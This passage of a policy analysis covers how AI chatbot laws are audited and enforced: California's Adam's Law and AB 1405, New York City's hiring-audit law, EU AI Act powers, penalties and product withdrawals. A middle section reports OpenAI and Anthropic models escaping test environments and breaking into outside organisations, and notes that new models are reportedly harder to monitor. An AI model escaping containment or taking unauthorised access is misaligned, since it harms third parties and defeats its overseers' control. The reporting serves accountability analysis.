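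The audit section doesn't mention access to the model, the hidden instructions or the filter, except through documents that describe them. It also doesn't require the auditor to hold any test conversations. She can open the public app, but she could meet the statute's requirements without doing so.

### Good documents and bad conversations

Suppose a large operator has a well-written crisis protocol. Its engineers tested the chatbot on 500 messages that openly mention suicide, and it gave a crisis line in 490 replies. A vice president signs off on every change to the filter. But teenagers often hint at suicidal thoughts without naming them, and in real conversations the chatbot misses half of the children who express such thoughts.

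An auditor who did only the minimum would probably write a favourable report, because the protocol exists, the staff followed it, and the documented tests had a 98% success rate. She might object that the test messages were too easy, but only if she asked to see them and knew enough about how teenagers write.

She could find the failures in conversation logs, which arguably count as documentation. A list of crisis referrals would mislead her because it contains only the cases the filter caught, so she would have to read conversations it did not flag. If one conversation in 1,000 involves suicidal thoughts and the filter misses half of those, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations has only about a 39% chance of including a miss. She would need about 6,000 for a 95% chance. Ten realistic test conversations involving suicidal thoughts would be more likely to expose the problem, since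 a filter that misses half of them at random has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching all ten.

| Problem at the operator | Would its documents reveal it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody did a risk assessment before launch | Yes | Nothing further needed |
| Staff skipped the filter reviews | Usually | Interviews with the engineers |
| Staff ignored complaints about missed referrals | Yes, if the auditor gets all the complaints | Complaints that parents sent to the attorney general |
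| Engineers tested only easy messages | Only if she reads the messages | Messages written by someone who works with teenagers |
| The chatbot fails in a way nobody has measured | No | Test conversations and a sample of unflagged logs |

Conversely, a company with no paperwork would get a bad report even if its chatbot treats children well. This seems unfair but is partly justified, because a test covers only the version tested, and the next audit may be two years away. A company that checks every update before release is more likely to catch the next failure than one whose current version happens to be safe. This is the best argument for auditing controls. It is also a reason to add a few dozen test conversations to the audit, which would cost little and show whether the controls have any effect.

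### Two versions of the same section

The legislature wrote two versions of the audit section of Adam's Law, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026. California statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January, so the second version applies.

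The second version omits the rules on auditors' independence, because AB 1405 has its own. It also omits the requirement that the lead auditor sign under penalty of perjury. The official summary of Adam's Law still lists that requirement, but the section containing it will never come into force. Under AB 1405, the auditor instead signs a dated statement that the audit followed that act's requirements.

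AB 1405's rules on independence apply to registered auditors, but the state doesn't have to start issuing registration numbers until 1 January 2029, which is also the deadline for the first child safety audits. An operator could therefore finish its first audit in December 2028 with an auditor those rules don't yet cover. Adam's Law would still require the auditor to be "independent", but the paragraphs explaining what that means are in the version that doesn't apply. An operator that wanted a lenient auditor could use one in 2028 and not need another audit until 2030, unless a riskier update required one sooner.

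### Who doesn't need an audit

Until 2032, the requirement doesn't apply to an operator with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The small company behind the fifteen-year-old's companion app would be exempt, and the companies behind Replika and Nomi almost certainly will be too. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, dedicated companion apps missed far more crisis referrals than general chatbots did. The early audits will therefore mostly cover the type that did better, general chatbots, if those count as companion chatbots at all. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the definition is broad enough to include them.

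The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, had argued, fairly, that audits would cost small companies disproportionately more. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold and 20% for a company with $5 million in revenue. But the danger to a child doesn't depend on the company's revenue. A threshold based on the number of child users would match the risk better, and a shorter, cheaper audit for small operators could have avoided much of the cost.

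Operators that don't allow children are also exempt, whatever their size. They must publish how they check users' ages, but no auditor has to confirm that the checks work. An operator whose ban on children is easy to get around could avoid the audit while thousands of children used its chatbot.

### From annual audits to summaries

An early version of SB 243, the 2025 law, required regular third-party audits with published summaries, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, but the legislature removed them. TechNet said the removal came after companies had shown how burdensome audits would be and how much proprietary information they would expose. SB 1119, the bill that became Adam's Law, brought the audits back in a stronger form in 2026 but then lost several of its stronger features.

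| | Draft of June 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year | Every two years, plus before some updates |
| Detailed audit rules | Attorney general writes them by 2028 | None specific to chatbots |
| What the attorney general gets | Every full report | A summary, and the full report for cause |
| Researchers | Access under confidentiality agreements | No right of access |
| What the public gets | Attorney general's annual report | High-level summary on the operator's website |
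| Small operators | Covered | Exempt until 2032 |

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made the most detailed case against the early version. They said there were too few AI auditors, and that European audits under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had cost companies millions of dollars in outside fees. As soon as one of those audits ended, the next had to begin. They also argued that an audit needs clear standards, and that none exist for judging how a platform affects a child's emotions. They asked the legislature to define the audit's role instead of leaving that to the attorney general, and they opposed giving researchers access to the reports.

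Supporters argued that audits would make companies accountable for products that had harmed children, but not all of them insisted on annual audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that wanted the bill to protect adults as well as children, also recommended audits every two years.

The longer cycle seems reasonable, particularly with an extra audit before riskier updates. Dropping the attorney general's rules is harder to defend, because the industry's own argument that audits fail without clear standards is a reason to write those standards. The final law lists what a report must contain, but it doesn't specify how much evidence an auditor needs before concluding that a crisis protocol works.

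The biggest loss is the automatic delivery of full reports to the attorney general. The operator now writes the summary, and one of its officers attests that it is accurate, expressly not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general needs cause to get the full report, and the operator may redact trade secrets and private information if it explains why. A misleading summary is unlikely to provide that cause, so the attorney general would need other evidence, such as undercover tests or complaints made through the public system that the law requires by 2028. The full report would stay confidential, but the attorney general could use it in an enforcement case.

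*A Victory for Children*, a California Senate press release, reports that the bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. It describes audits "with findings submitted to the California Attorney General", but the Attorney General receives the operator's account of the findings, not the auditor's own report.

### Who pays, who chooses and who checks the auditor?

The operator chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for audits of their accounts. An auditor who gets a reputation for harsh reports may lose clients, even if nobody asks her to change a report.

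AB 1405 limits the most obvious conflicts of interest. A registered auditor can't audit a system she helped build, and she can't have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair her independence. Nobody may work on an audit of a company where they held a relevant job in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final act only bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so they could start negotiating as soon as that work ends.

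The act requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but there may be none for a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager. Each auditor has to file its operating procedure with the state, which will at least let outsiders compare how different firms work, although trade secrets in it can stay hidden.

Registration doesn't test an auditor's competence. The state's Government Operations Agency will publish what auditors submit, along with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors can't fire employees for reporting violations. But the act doesn't require the agency to repeat a sample of audits, so a careless audit that nobody complains about will probably go unnoticed.

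AB 1405 treats licensed accountants separately from other auditors. They satisfy its independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Their professional body in California had argued that checking companies' statements about AI was already part of their work. These provisions should ease the shortage of auditors, since large accounting firms already know how to examine internal controls. But these firms have much less experience judging whether a chatbot's reply would harm a thirteen-year-old, so they would need to bring in people with that experience.

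The register could make the shortage worse if it is expensive to join. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered all of that, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The agency may charge less, but the state would then have to cover the rest.

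One of AB 1405's best provisions requires the report to describe the audit's limitations, including any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. An auditor who saw only documents would have to disclose that she never examined the running product. Unfortunately, Adam's Law doesn't include these limitations among the subjects that the summary for the attorney general must cover.

### New York City's experience

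The best evidence on how AI audit mandates work comes from New York City, which has enforced one since July 2023. The city's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The audit consists mostly of dividing the rate at which the tool selects each group by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing that number.

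Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audit reports and notices to candidates at 391 employers. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the employers without a posted audit were breaking the law, because some may not use such a tool and others may have decided that theirs isn't covered. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether theirs does.

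Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had an incentive to decide that the law didn't apply to them. A reader can't tell which explanation is right from the published audits alone.

The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) examined how New York City enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two, probably in part because a rejected applicant usually has no way of knowing that software was involved. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline also never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The comptroller recommended that the department look for violations more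 actively, and the department accepted most of the recommendations.

Newer audit laws leave companies less room to decide that they aren't covered. Adam's Law doesn't depend on how much weight a person gives to the software's output, and a company as large as OpenAI can't plausibly say that it falls below the revenue threshold. But part of New York's problem will return for less prominent operators. If a chatbot company has no audit summary on its website in spring 2029, a parent won't easily know whether its revenue was too low, it officially bans children, or it skipped the audit. California could avoid this by requiring exempt operators to post a sentence saying why they're exempt.

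### Assurance levels at frontier companies

For audits of the largest AI developers, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that make explicit how much confidence a report deserves. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Adam's Law guarantees only an audit based on documents the operator supplied, which would rank low on any such scale.

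A mid-2026 draft of California's SB 813, which Newsom signed together with AB 1405, would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems that substantially exceed it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. These standards grade how good the system is, whereas Brundage and colleagues grade how sure the auditor can be. A company could meet the higher standard on thin evidence, or only the minimum on very strong evidence, so a useful certificate would give both grades.

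According to the California Senate, SB 813 as signed is a voluntary framework under the Government Operations Agency, which will designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both this law and AB 1405 because they would give California its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both. By contrast, an Illinois law signed in July requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

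At the federal level, the commitment to hire outside auditors is voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, the first deadline to follow from the accord. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

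The companies may therefore have to choose their auditors a month before they know what the auditors will measure them against. That could work if the contracts leave the scope open. But a signed contract on 31 December will show only that a company has an auditor. How much the audit can establish will depend on whether the auditor can examine running systems as well as documents, whether the company can dismiss the auditor over an unfavourable finding, and who besides the company can read the report.

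## What can regulators demand and impose, and what have they done?

Regulators have more power than an auditor whom the company chooses and pays. EU regulators can demand documents, access to a model and access to the computers that run it, and they can fine a company that refuses. American regulators mostly use lawsuits and subpoenas, which order a company to hand over evidence.

Few cases have reached a result yet. By early December 2026, the European Commission had questioned more than 30 AI companies under the AI Act but had announced no formal proceedings or fines. Eight American states had sued OpenAI, but their claims were still unproven.

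### Who enforces which rule in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and for the systems that companies build with them. The duties at the deployment interface, including the AI notice and the marking of generated content, apply to systems. An inspector who finds a chatbot without the AI notice therefore has to work out which authority is responsible for that product.

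According to Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, only the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on models, while national authorities enforce the rules on systems. The AI Omnibus of July 2026 reduced the national authorities' role by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for a system's provider if the same company or corporate group also developed the model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. There are a few exceptions, such as certain systems that police forces provide.

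| Possible breach | Who enforces |
|---|---|
| A developer didn't assess its model's large-scale risks | AI Office |
| ChatGPT doesn't tell users that it is an AI | AI Office, because OpenAI also developed the model |
| A chatbot inside a very large social network doesn't tell users | AI Office |
| A small companion app that rents its model doesn't tell users | National authority |
| An advertising agency uses ChatGPT to make a deepfake and publishes it without a label | National authority |

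This puts the most widely used chatbots under one regulator, which avoids conflicting national decisions about the same product. Smaller products stay with national authorities, which some countries were slow to set up. Member states had to name these authorities by August 2025, but in March 2026 Marcelin found only 8 of the 27 on the Commission's list of contact points. More may have joined since. That August, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still warned that enforcement would depend on countries properly designating and funding their authorities.

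The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on someone else's model. The small company behind the companion app could use the last of these to report its model supplier. A parent with a complaint about the app itself would have to go to the national authority. If a national authority suspects a problem with a product that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

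### From an information request to a fine

For general-purpose models, a case can go through five stages:

1. The AI Office asks the provider for documents and information, such as the results of its safety tests.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Office is investigating a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself and demand access for that purpose.
3. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market.
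4. The Commission opens formal proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider gets at least 21 days to reply in writing.
5. The Commission closes the case, or it finds a breach and can impose a fine.

The Commission can demand access or order interim measures before it opens proceedings, so the stages listed are not a fixed sequence. To order interim measures, it needs only evidence that points to a breach at first sight and an urgent risk of serious damage. This low standard is sensible if a model is already doing harm, since a full case may take years, but a provider could lose months of sales over a suspicion that turns out to be wrong.

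A case can also end in a settlement. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how a provider can offer commitments to reduce a large-scale risk, and how the Commission can make them legally binding and then declare that it sees no need for further action. EU competition law has a similar procedure. A binding commitment may be more useful to an inspector than a fine if she can check it, such as a promise to use a particular filter for every account. A promise to "improve safety" would be as hard to check as the open standards in the chatbot laws.

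### What access to a model can show

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the European Commission can demand when it evaluates a model. The regulation has applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Besides an API, access can include the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. The Commission can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

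This would solve several problems that outside testers face. Someone with access to the servers can check which version of the model is running instead of inferring it from the replies. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so a provider couldn't stretch a large test over months by applying an ordinary customer's message limit. The provider must ensure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation. A hidden filter that improved only the answers the Commission receives would arguably be such a constraint, so using one would itself be a breach.

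The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that could record its tests, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Without logs, the provider can't easily collect the questions and fix the model for those alone. But the provider has to know which requests come from the Commission to avoid logging them, so an evaluator should still compare the answers with those that an unidentified customer gets.

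Independent experts can carry out the evaluation for the Commission. The Commission has to consider their links to AI providers, including any contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but doesn't choose one, whereas under Adam's Law the operator picks its own auditor.

An evaluation of this kind tests the model, so it could show that a model often encourages self-harm, which would be useful to know for every product built on it. But it couldn't show whether the small company's app displays an AI notice, or whether the app's hidden instructions tell the chatbot to deny being a machine.

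### Inspecting the product itself

The Omnibus gave the AI Office separate powers over the systems it supervises, such as ChatGPT. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices during an inspection. They can also order the company to give them access to the system and explain how it works. If most of the company's staff and servers are in California, officials may not learn much by entering its Dublin office, and the orders for access will matter more.

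The AI Office can also order a company to retain data and documents. This matters for chatbots because logs and old configurations can disappear before an inspector knows she needs them. An order early in an inquiry could preserve, for example, the hidden instructions a chatbot had in the week it gave a child no crisis referral, but it can't recover conversations the company has already deleted.

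EU product law also lets market surveillance authorities obtain samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act extends that power to AI systems and lets authorities use it remotely. An inspector could therefore open accounts as an ordinary customer and save the conversations before telling the company. The AI Office has to notify a company when it starts a formal investigation, but it can use its powers before then. National authorities can also work undercover, so the inspector responsible for the small companion app can use the app as a customer would, as well as read the company's documents.

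### The maximum fines

The maximum fine depends on which rule the company broke and on the company's size. For most breaches, the Act sets a fixed amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is the higher of the two for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one.

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of turnover | Ceiling for a small company |
|---|---|---|---|
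| Model rules, including refusing access | €15 million | 3% | The higher, as for large companies |
| AI notice or content marking | €15 million | 3% | The lower |
| Prohibited practice, such as a "nudification" app | €35 million | 7% | The lower |
| Misleading information about a system | €7.5 million | 1% | The lower |

Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A companion app company with a turnover of €5 million would face a fine of at most €150,000 for a missing AI notice. The lower maximum protects small companies from ruin over an honest mistake, but it also leaves them with little to fear from breaking the rule deliberately, even though a lonely teenager may rely more on their product than on ChatGPT.

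For systems that the AI Office supervises, daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover can force a company to answer a compulsory request, accept an inspection or carry out a correction. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover would pay up to about €2.7 million a day.

### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. Providers of the most capable models got extra questions about their duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative, but it now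 expects companies to have their documentation ready.

AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright. The Commission didn't name the companies. Such requests come before any formal investigation and aren't accusations.

Two incidents from the summer then led to more pointed questions. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

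On 9 October, the Commission's scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control. The panel can issue a formal alert about a large-scale risk, which would give the AI Office grounds to evaluate a model even if the company had answered every question. In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

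Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies.

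This is a fairly quick start. The Commission also opened its first cases under the Digital Services Act within months of gaining its powers, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. A decision on OpenAI or Anthropic could easily take longer.

The reported inquiries concern security, testing and copyright rather than the interface rules, such as those requiring AI notices and marked images. That may reflect the AI Office's priorities and small staff, and the marking duty began applying to older systems only on 2 December. The absence of a public case about a chatbot's notice isn't evidence that chatbots comply.

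Most of what the Office has collected so far also comes from the companies themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations and to use its stronger powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Building capacity is the more practical request, because the power to demand a model's weights is of little use without people who know how to analyse them. Christoph cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

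### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Nobody disputes that the two companies' agents broke into other organisations, but people disagree about whether the AI Act applied at the time, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays two opposing views from Euronews on whether the EU AI Act applies to a model that escapes. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one a company has put into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus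 escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading fits the words "put into service" better, since a company that loses control of an agent hasn't supplied it to anybody. The Commission can also rely on two other passages. One excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, and an agent inside Hugging Face's servers was operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and neither company intended its agents to break into anything.

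The other passage seems more promising. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The people who spoke to Bloomberg similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that the duty covers only models they have already put on the EU market, and that the models in the tests hadn't been released there yet. No court has decided the point.

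The answer will affect how early a regulator can act. If the Commission is right, it can examine how a company contains an unreleased agent, at least after an escape. If Scannell is right, a company could repeat the mistake in its next test without breaching the Act, although ordinary laws on hacking and liability would still apply.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits in the United States

American regulators have no general right to log in to a company's model. They have to demand specific evidence and, if the company resists, persuade a judge to order the company to hand it over.

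The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Bot Mutiny also relays an Axios report that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents about safety incidents. Such a demand works much like a subpoena and does not show that the company has done anything wrong. States can also start by demanding evidence, as California has done with a subpoena.

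Eight states went further in October and sued OpenAI. Levy reports that they allege ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults, in violation of state consumer protection laws. One activist called this the most significant coordinated state action yet against an AI company.

Consumer protection laws are much older than chatbots and don't mention crisis referrals or AI notices, so a state that sues under them has to convince the court that the company misled people or treated them unfairly. This is harder to prove than a missed one-hour limit, but the state can sue over conversations that took place before any chatbot statute applied. It can also use the company's own promises as evidence. If an operator tells parents that its chatbot refers suicidal users to help, and tests show that it usually doesn't, the promise may be deceptive whether or not a statute requires referrals.

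A lawsuit also lets a state investigate. Before a trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. The state could use it to ask for the system prompts, the filter's test results and the messages in which staff discussed known failures, none of which an outside tester can get. Discovery can take years, though, and the court may keep much of the material confidential, so the public may learn little if the case settles.

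Private parties can also sue, even if the state doesn't act. California's SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. But people are less likely to sue when they don't know that something went wrong, and a child who never got a crisis referral may not know that the law required one.

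Bot Mutiny also lists a different kind of private case, over the Hugging Face incident. A legal nonprofit is suing OpenAI in San Francisco, arguing that the hack broke a state computer crime law. OpenAI says the case has no merit. The appeals court's August ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent may be relevant, because it treated the agent as a tool and the customer as its user. No customer sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, so on that reasoning the most likely user is OpenAI itself. The nonprofit would probably still have to show that OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

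Injunctions can work quickly, but they can also be short-lived. The order Amazon won against Perplexity lasted from March until August, when the appeals court lifted it. An injunction about a chatbot also needs wording that somebody can check. An order to show the AI notice every hour is easy to monitor, but an order not to encourage self-harm leaves the same dispute about failure rates as the statute, with more serious consequences for a violation.

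There seems to have been no public enforcement case yet under a companion chatbot statute itself. Such a case would be more informative than the current suits because a court would have to decide what counts as a crisis referral or a reasonable measure. The delay isn't very surprising, since the oldest of these laws has applied for only about a year and most of the stricter duties start in 2027.

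### Counting children or counting violations

Adam's Law sets a civil penalty of $5,000 for each affected child if the operator was negligent, and $15,000 if the violation was intentional. New York's October law allows up to $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). Levy adds that New York's attorney general can also seek damages, the destruction of data and the shutdown of the chatbot.

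The California penalty grows with the number of children affected, so a prosecutor has to establish that number. If an operator never switched on the one-hour limit, the violation may have affected every child with an account, and the operator's records should contain that count. If its crisis filter missed some suicidal messages, somebody has to find the children who sent them, because those children won't be on the company's list of referrals.

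In New York, the maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose an operator offers 20,000 children a banned feature, such as flattering messages. The maximum is $25,000 if offering the feature is one violation, and $500 million if each child is a separate one. If each message also counted separately, the total would soon exceed the value of the company. A court would be unlikely to impose that much, but an operator deciding how much to spend on compliance can't know where in this range its penalty would fall.

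Internal documents can raise the penalty by showing that a violation was intentional rather than negligent. If 20,000 children were affected, proof of intent would raise the California penalty from $100 million to $300 million. A single message in which a manager decided to leave out the limit because it reduced usage could provide that proof. Hidden instructions might also show intent, since somebody had to write them.

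### When does a penalty deter?

A company that cares only about money will comply if the expected penalty is greater than what it saves by breaking the rule:

*p* × *F* > *S*

Here *p* is the chance that the company has to pay in a given year, *F* is the penalty and *S* is the yearly saving. The condition is the same if the violation goes on for several years. If the chance of being caught is *p* each year, the violation lasts 1/*p* years on average, so the company saves *S*/*p* in total and pays *F* once. Breaking the rule is therefore profitable unless *F* is greater than *S*/*p*.

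Suppose an app has 20,000 child users in California, and that each of the violations below would save it $2 million a year.

| Violation | Children affected | Penalty | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No session limit, negligent | 20,000 | $100 million | 2% |
| Missed crisis referrals, negligent | 200 | $1 million | Even certainty isn't enough |
| Missed crisis referrals, intentional | 200 | $3 million | 67% |

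Per-child penalties therefore deter violations that affect every child more strongly than rare ones, even though a missed crisis referral can be far more serious than a long session. A company that skipped the better filter for this reason would risk the penalty rate for intentional violations, but a prosecutor would need evidence of the decision. Lawsuits by injured families add to the expected cost and matter most for these rare, serious failures. A law could also set a minimum penalty for failures in a crisis, regardless of how many children were affected.

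The EU's turnover-based fines produce a different pattern. Suppose a large company with €20 billion in turnover saves €20 million a year by neglecting the marking duty. The maximum fine is €600 million, so a 3.3% chance of paying it is enough to deter the company. If the regulator usually imposes a tenth of the maximum, the chance has to be 33%. For the companion app company with €5 million in turnover, deterring a saving of even €100,000 takes a 67% chance of the maximum fine. Small companies therefore need the closest monitoring, which is mostly the responsibility of the national authorities.

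The chance of paying a penalty is also lower than the chance of being noticed. If inspectors notice 30% of violations and can prove half of those, *p* is 15%, and the penalty has to be nearly seven times the saving. In the formula, doubling the share of noticed violations that inspectors can prove therefore has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

Raising the chance of being caught may work better than raising the penalty, because a company can't pay more than it has. For an app company worth $3 million, a $100 million penalty deters no more than a $3 million one, so the chance of being caught needed to deter it rises from 2% to 67%.

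Real companies aren't this calculating. Bad publicity may cost a large company more than any fine, and many engineers would rather build a safe product. Some companies don't know that a rule applies to them, so the penalty can't deter them. But the formula is useful for spotting penalties that are too small even in theory, such as a $1 million penalty for a violation that saves $2 million.

### Taking a product off the market

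A regulator that can stop sales doesn't need to work out how large a fine should be. The AI Office's most severe measures are making a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and New York's attorney general can ask for a chatbot to be shut down. A company that has to stop selling its product loses revenue every day until it fixes the problem, so it loses more the more successful the product is and the longer the fix takes.

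On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, gives this account and argues that the government's actions amount to a licensing system in practice.

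A product that earns $1 million a day would lose $19 million in sales over those 19 days. No AI Act case could have reached a fine in that time, because the provider gets at least 21 days just to answer the preliminary findings. But the case didn't involve interface rules, and it is weak evidence of whether a regulator would withdraw a chatbot over a missing notice or a faulty crisis filter. Export controls also have a different purpose and don't produce a public, tested finding that the product broke a safety rule.

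Withdrawal harms people who did nothing wrong. If a regulator removes a model, every small company that rents it has to find another, which may behave differently with the same filter and hidden instructions. Users of a companion chatbot may suddenly lose something they depend on, which could endanger the people a crisis rule is meant to protect. A regulator may therefore hesitate to use the power, and a company may count on that.

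More limited orders avoid some of the damage. A regulator could stop an app from accepting new child accounts until its age check works, or require it to turn off a romantic role-play feature while the rest stays available. Existing users would keep most of the product, and an inspector could check compliance the same day with a test phone. If a chatbot fails to refer users in crisis to help, the order could require the operator to display a crisis line number at all times until it repairs the filter.

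## Why is enforcement harder across many developers?

An order to display a crisis line fixes only one app. Rauh and colleagues cite counts of 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025, and there are probably more now. In November 2025, they made their own list from an earlier survey and a search of Google's app store, and found a little over 130. The two 2025 counts differ so much partly because nobody keeps an official register, so an inspector can't be sure which products exist.

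### How long it would take to test them all

The table assumes, as before, conversations of 20 turns and ten seconds for each reply.

| Test | One app | 337 apps |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice, age settings and time limits, by hand | Half a day | 169 working days |
| 300 clean conversations, to rule out a failure rate above 1% | 17 hours | 234 days |
| 30,000 clean conversations, to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 | 69 days | 64 years |

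The last two rows assume one account chatting around the clock. Software can do this, and ten phones running it at once would finish the middle row in under a month. The human work is harder to speed up. If one inspector needs two weeks per app to set up accounts, read flagged conversations and prepare evidence for a court, 337 apps would take about 15 years. A team of five would need three years, and by then many of the early findings would describe versions that no longer exist.

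Enforcers have done much less than this. When the comptroller reported in 2025, New York City had reviewed only 32 companies under its hiring-software law. The 160 staff recommended for the EU's AI Office would supervise general-purpose models, not small companion apps.

### Two companies behind one reply

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that a talking teddy bear called Kumma had told testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sexual topics. OpenAI, which supplied the bear's AI model, suspended access for FoloToy, the company that sold the bear. FoloToy withdrew the bear, then put it back on sale within weeks, after what it called a safety review.

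FoloToy could probably have prevented those replies with a stricter filter, or OpenAI with a more cautious model. Each company can blame the other, and an outside tester usually can't tell which layer failed.

California holds the operator responsible, which gives an injured family somebody to sue. But a small operator can't retrain a rented model to fix a flaw, and every other app on that model may have the same one. Regulators could learn more from each test by requiring operators to tell them which model they use. If five apps on one model miss the same kind of crisis message and apps on other models don't, the inspector should write to the model's supplier, which may be able to fix all five at once.

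### Weights that anyone can run

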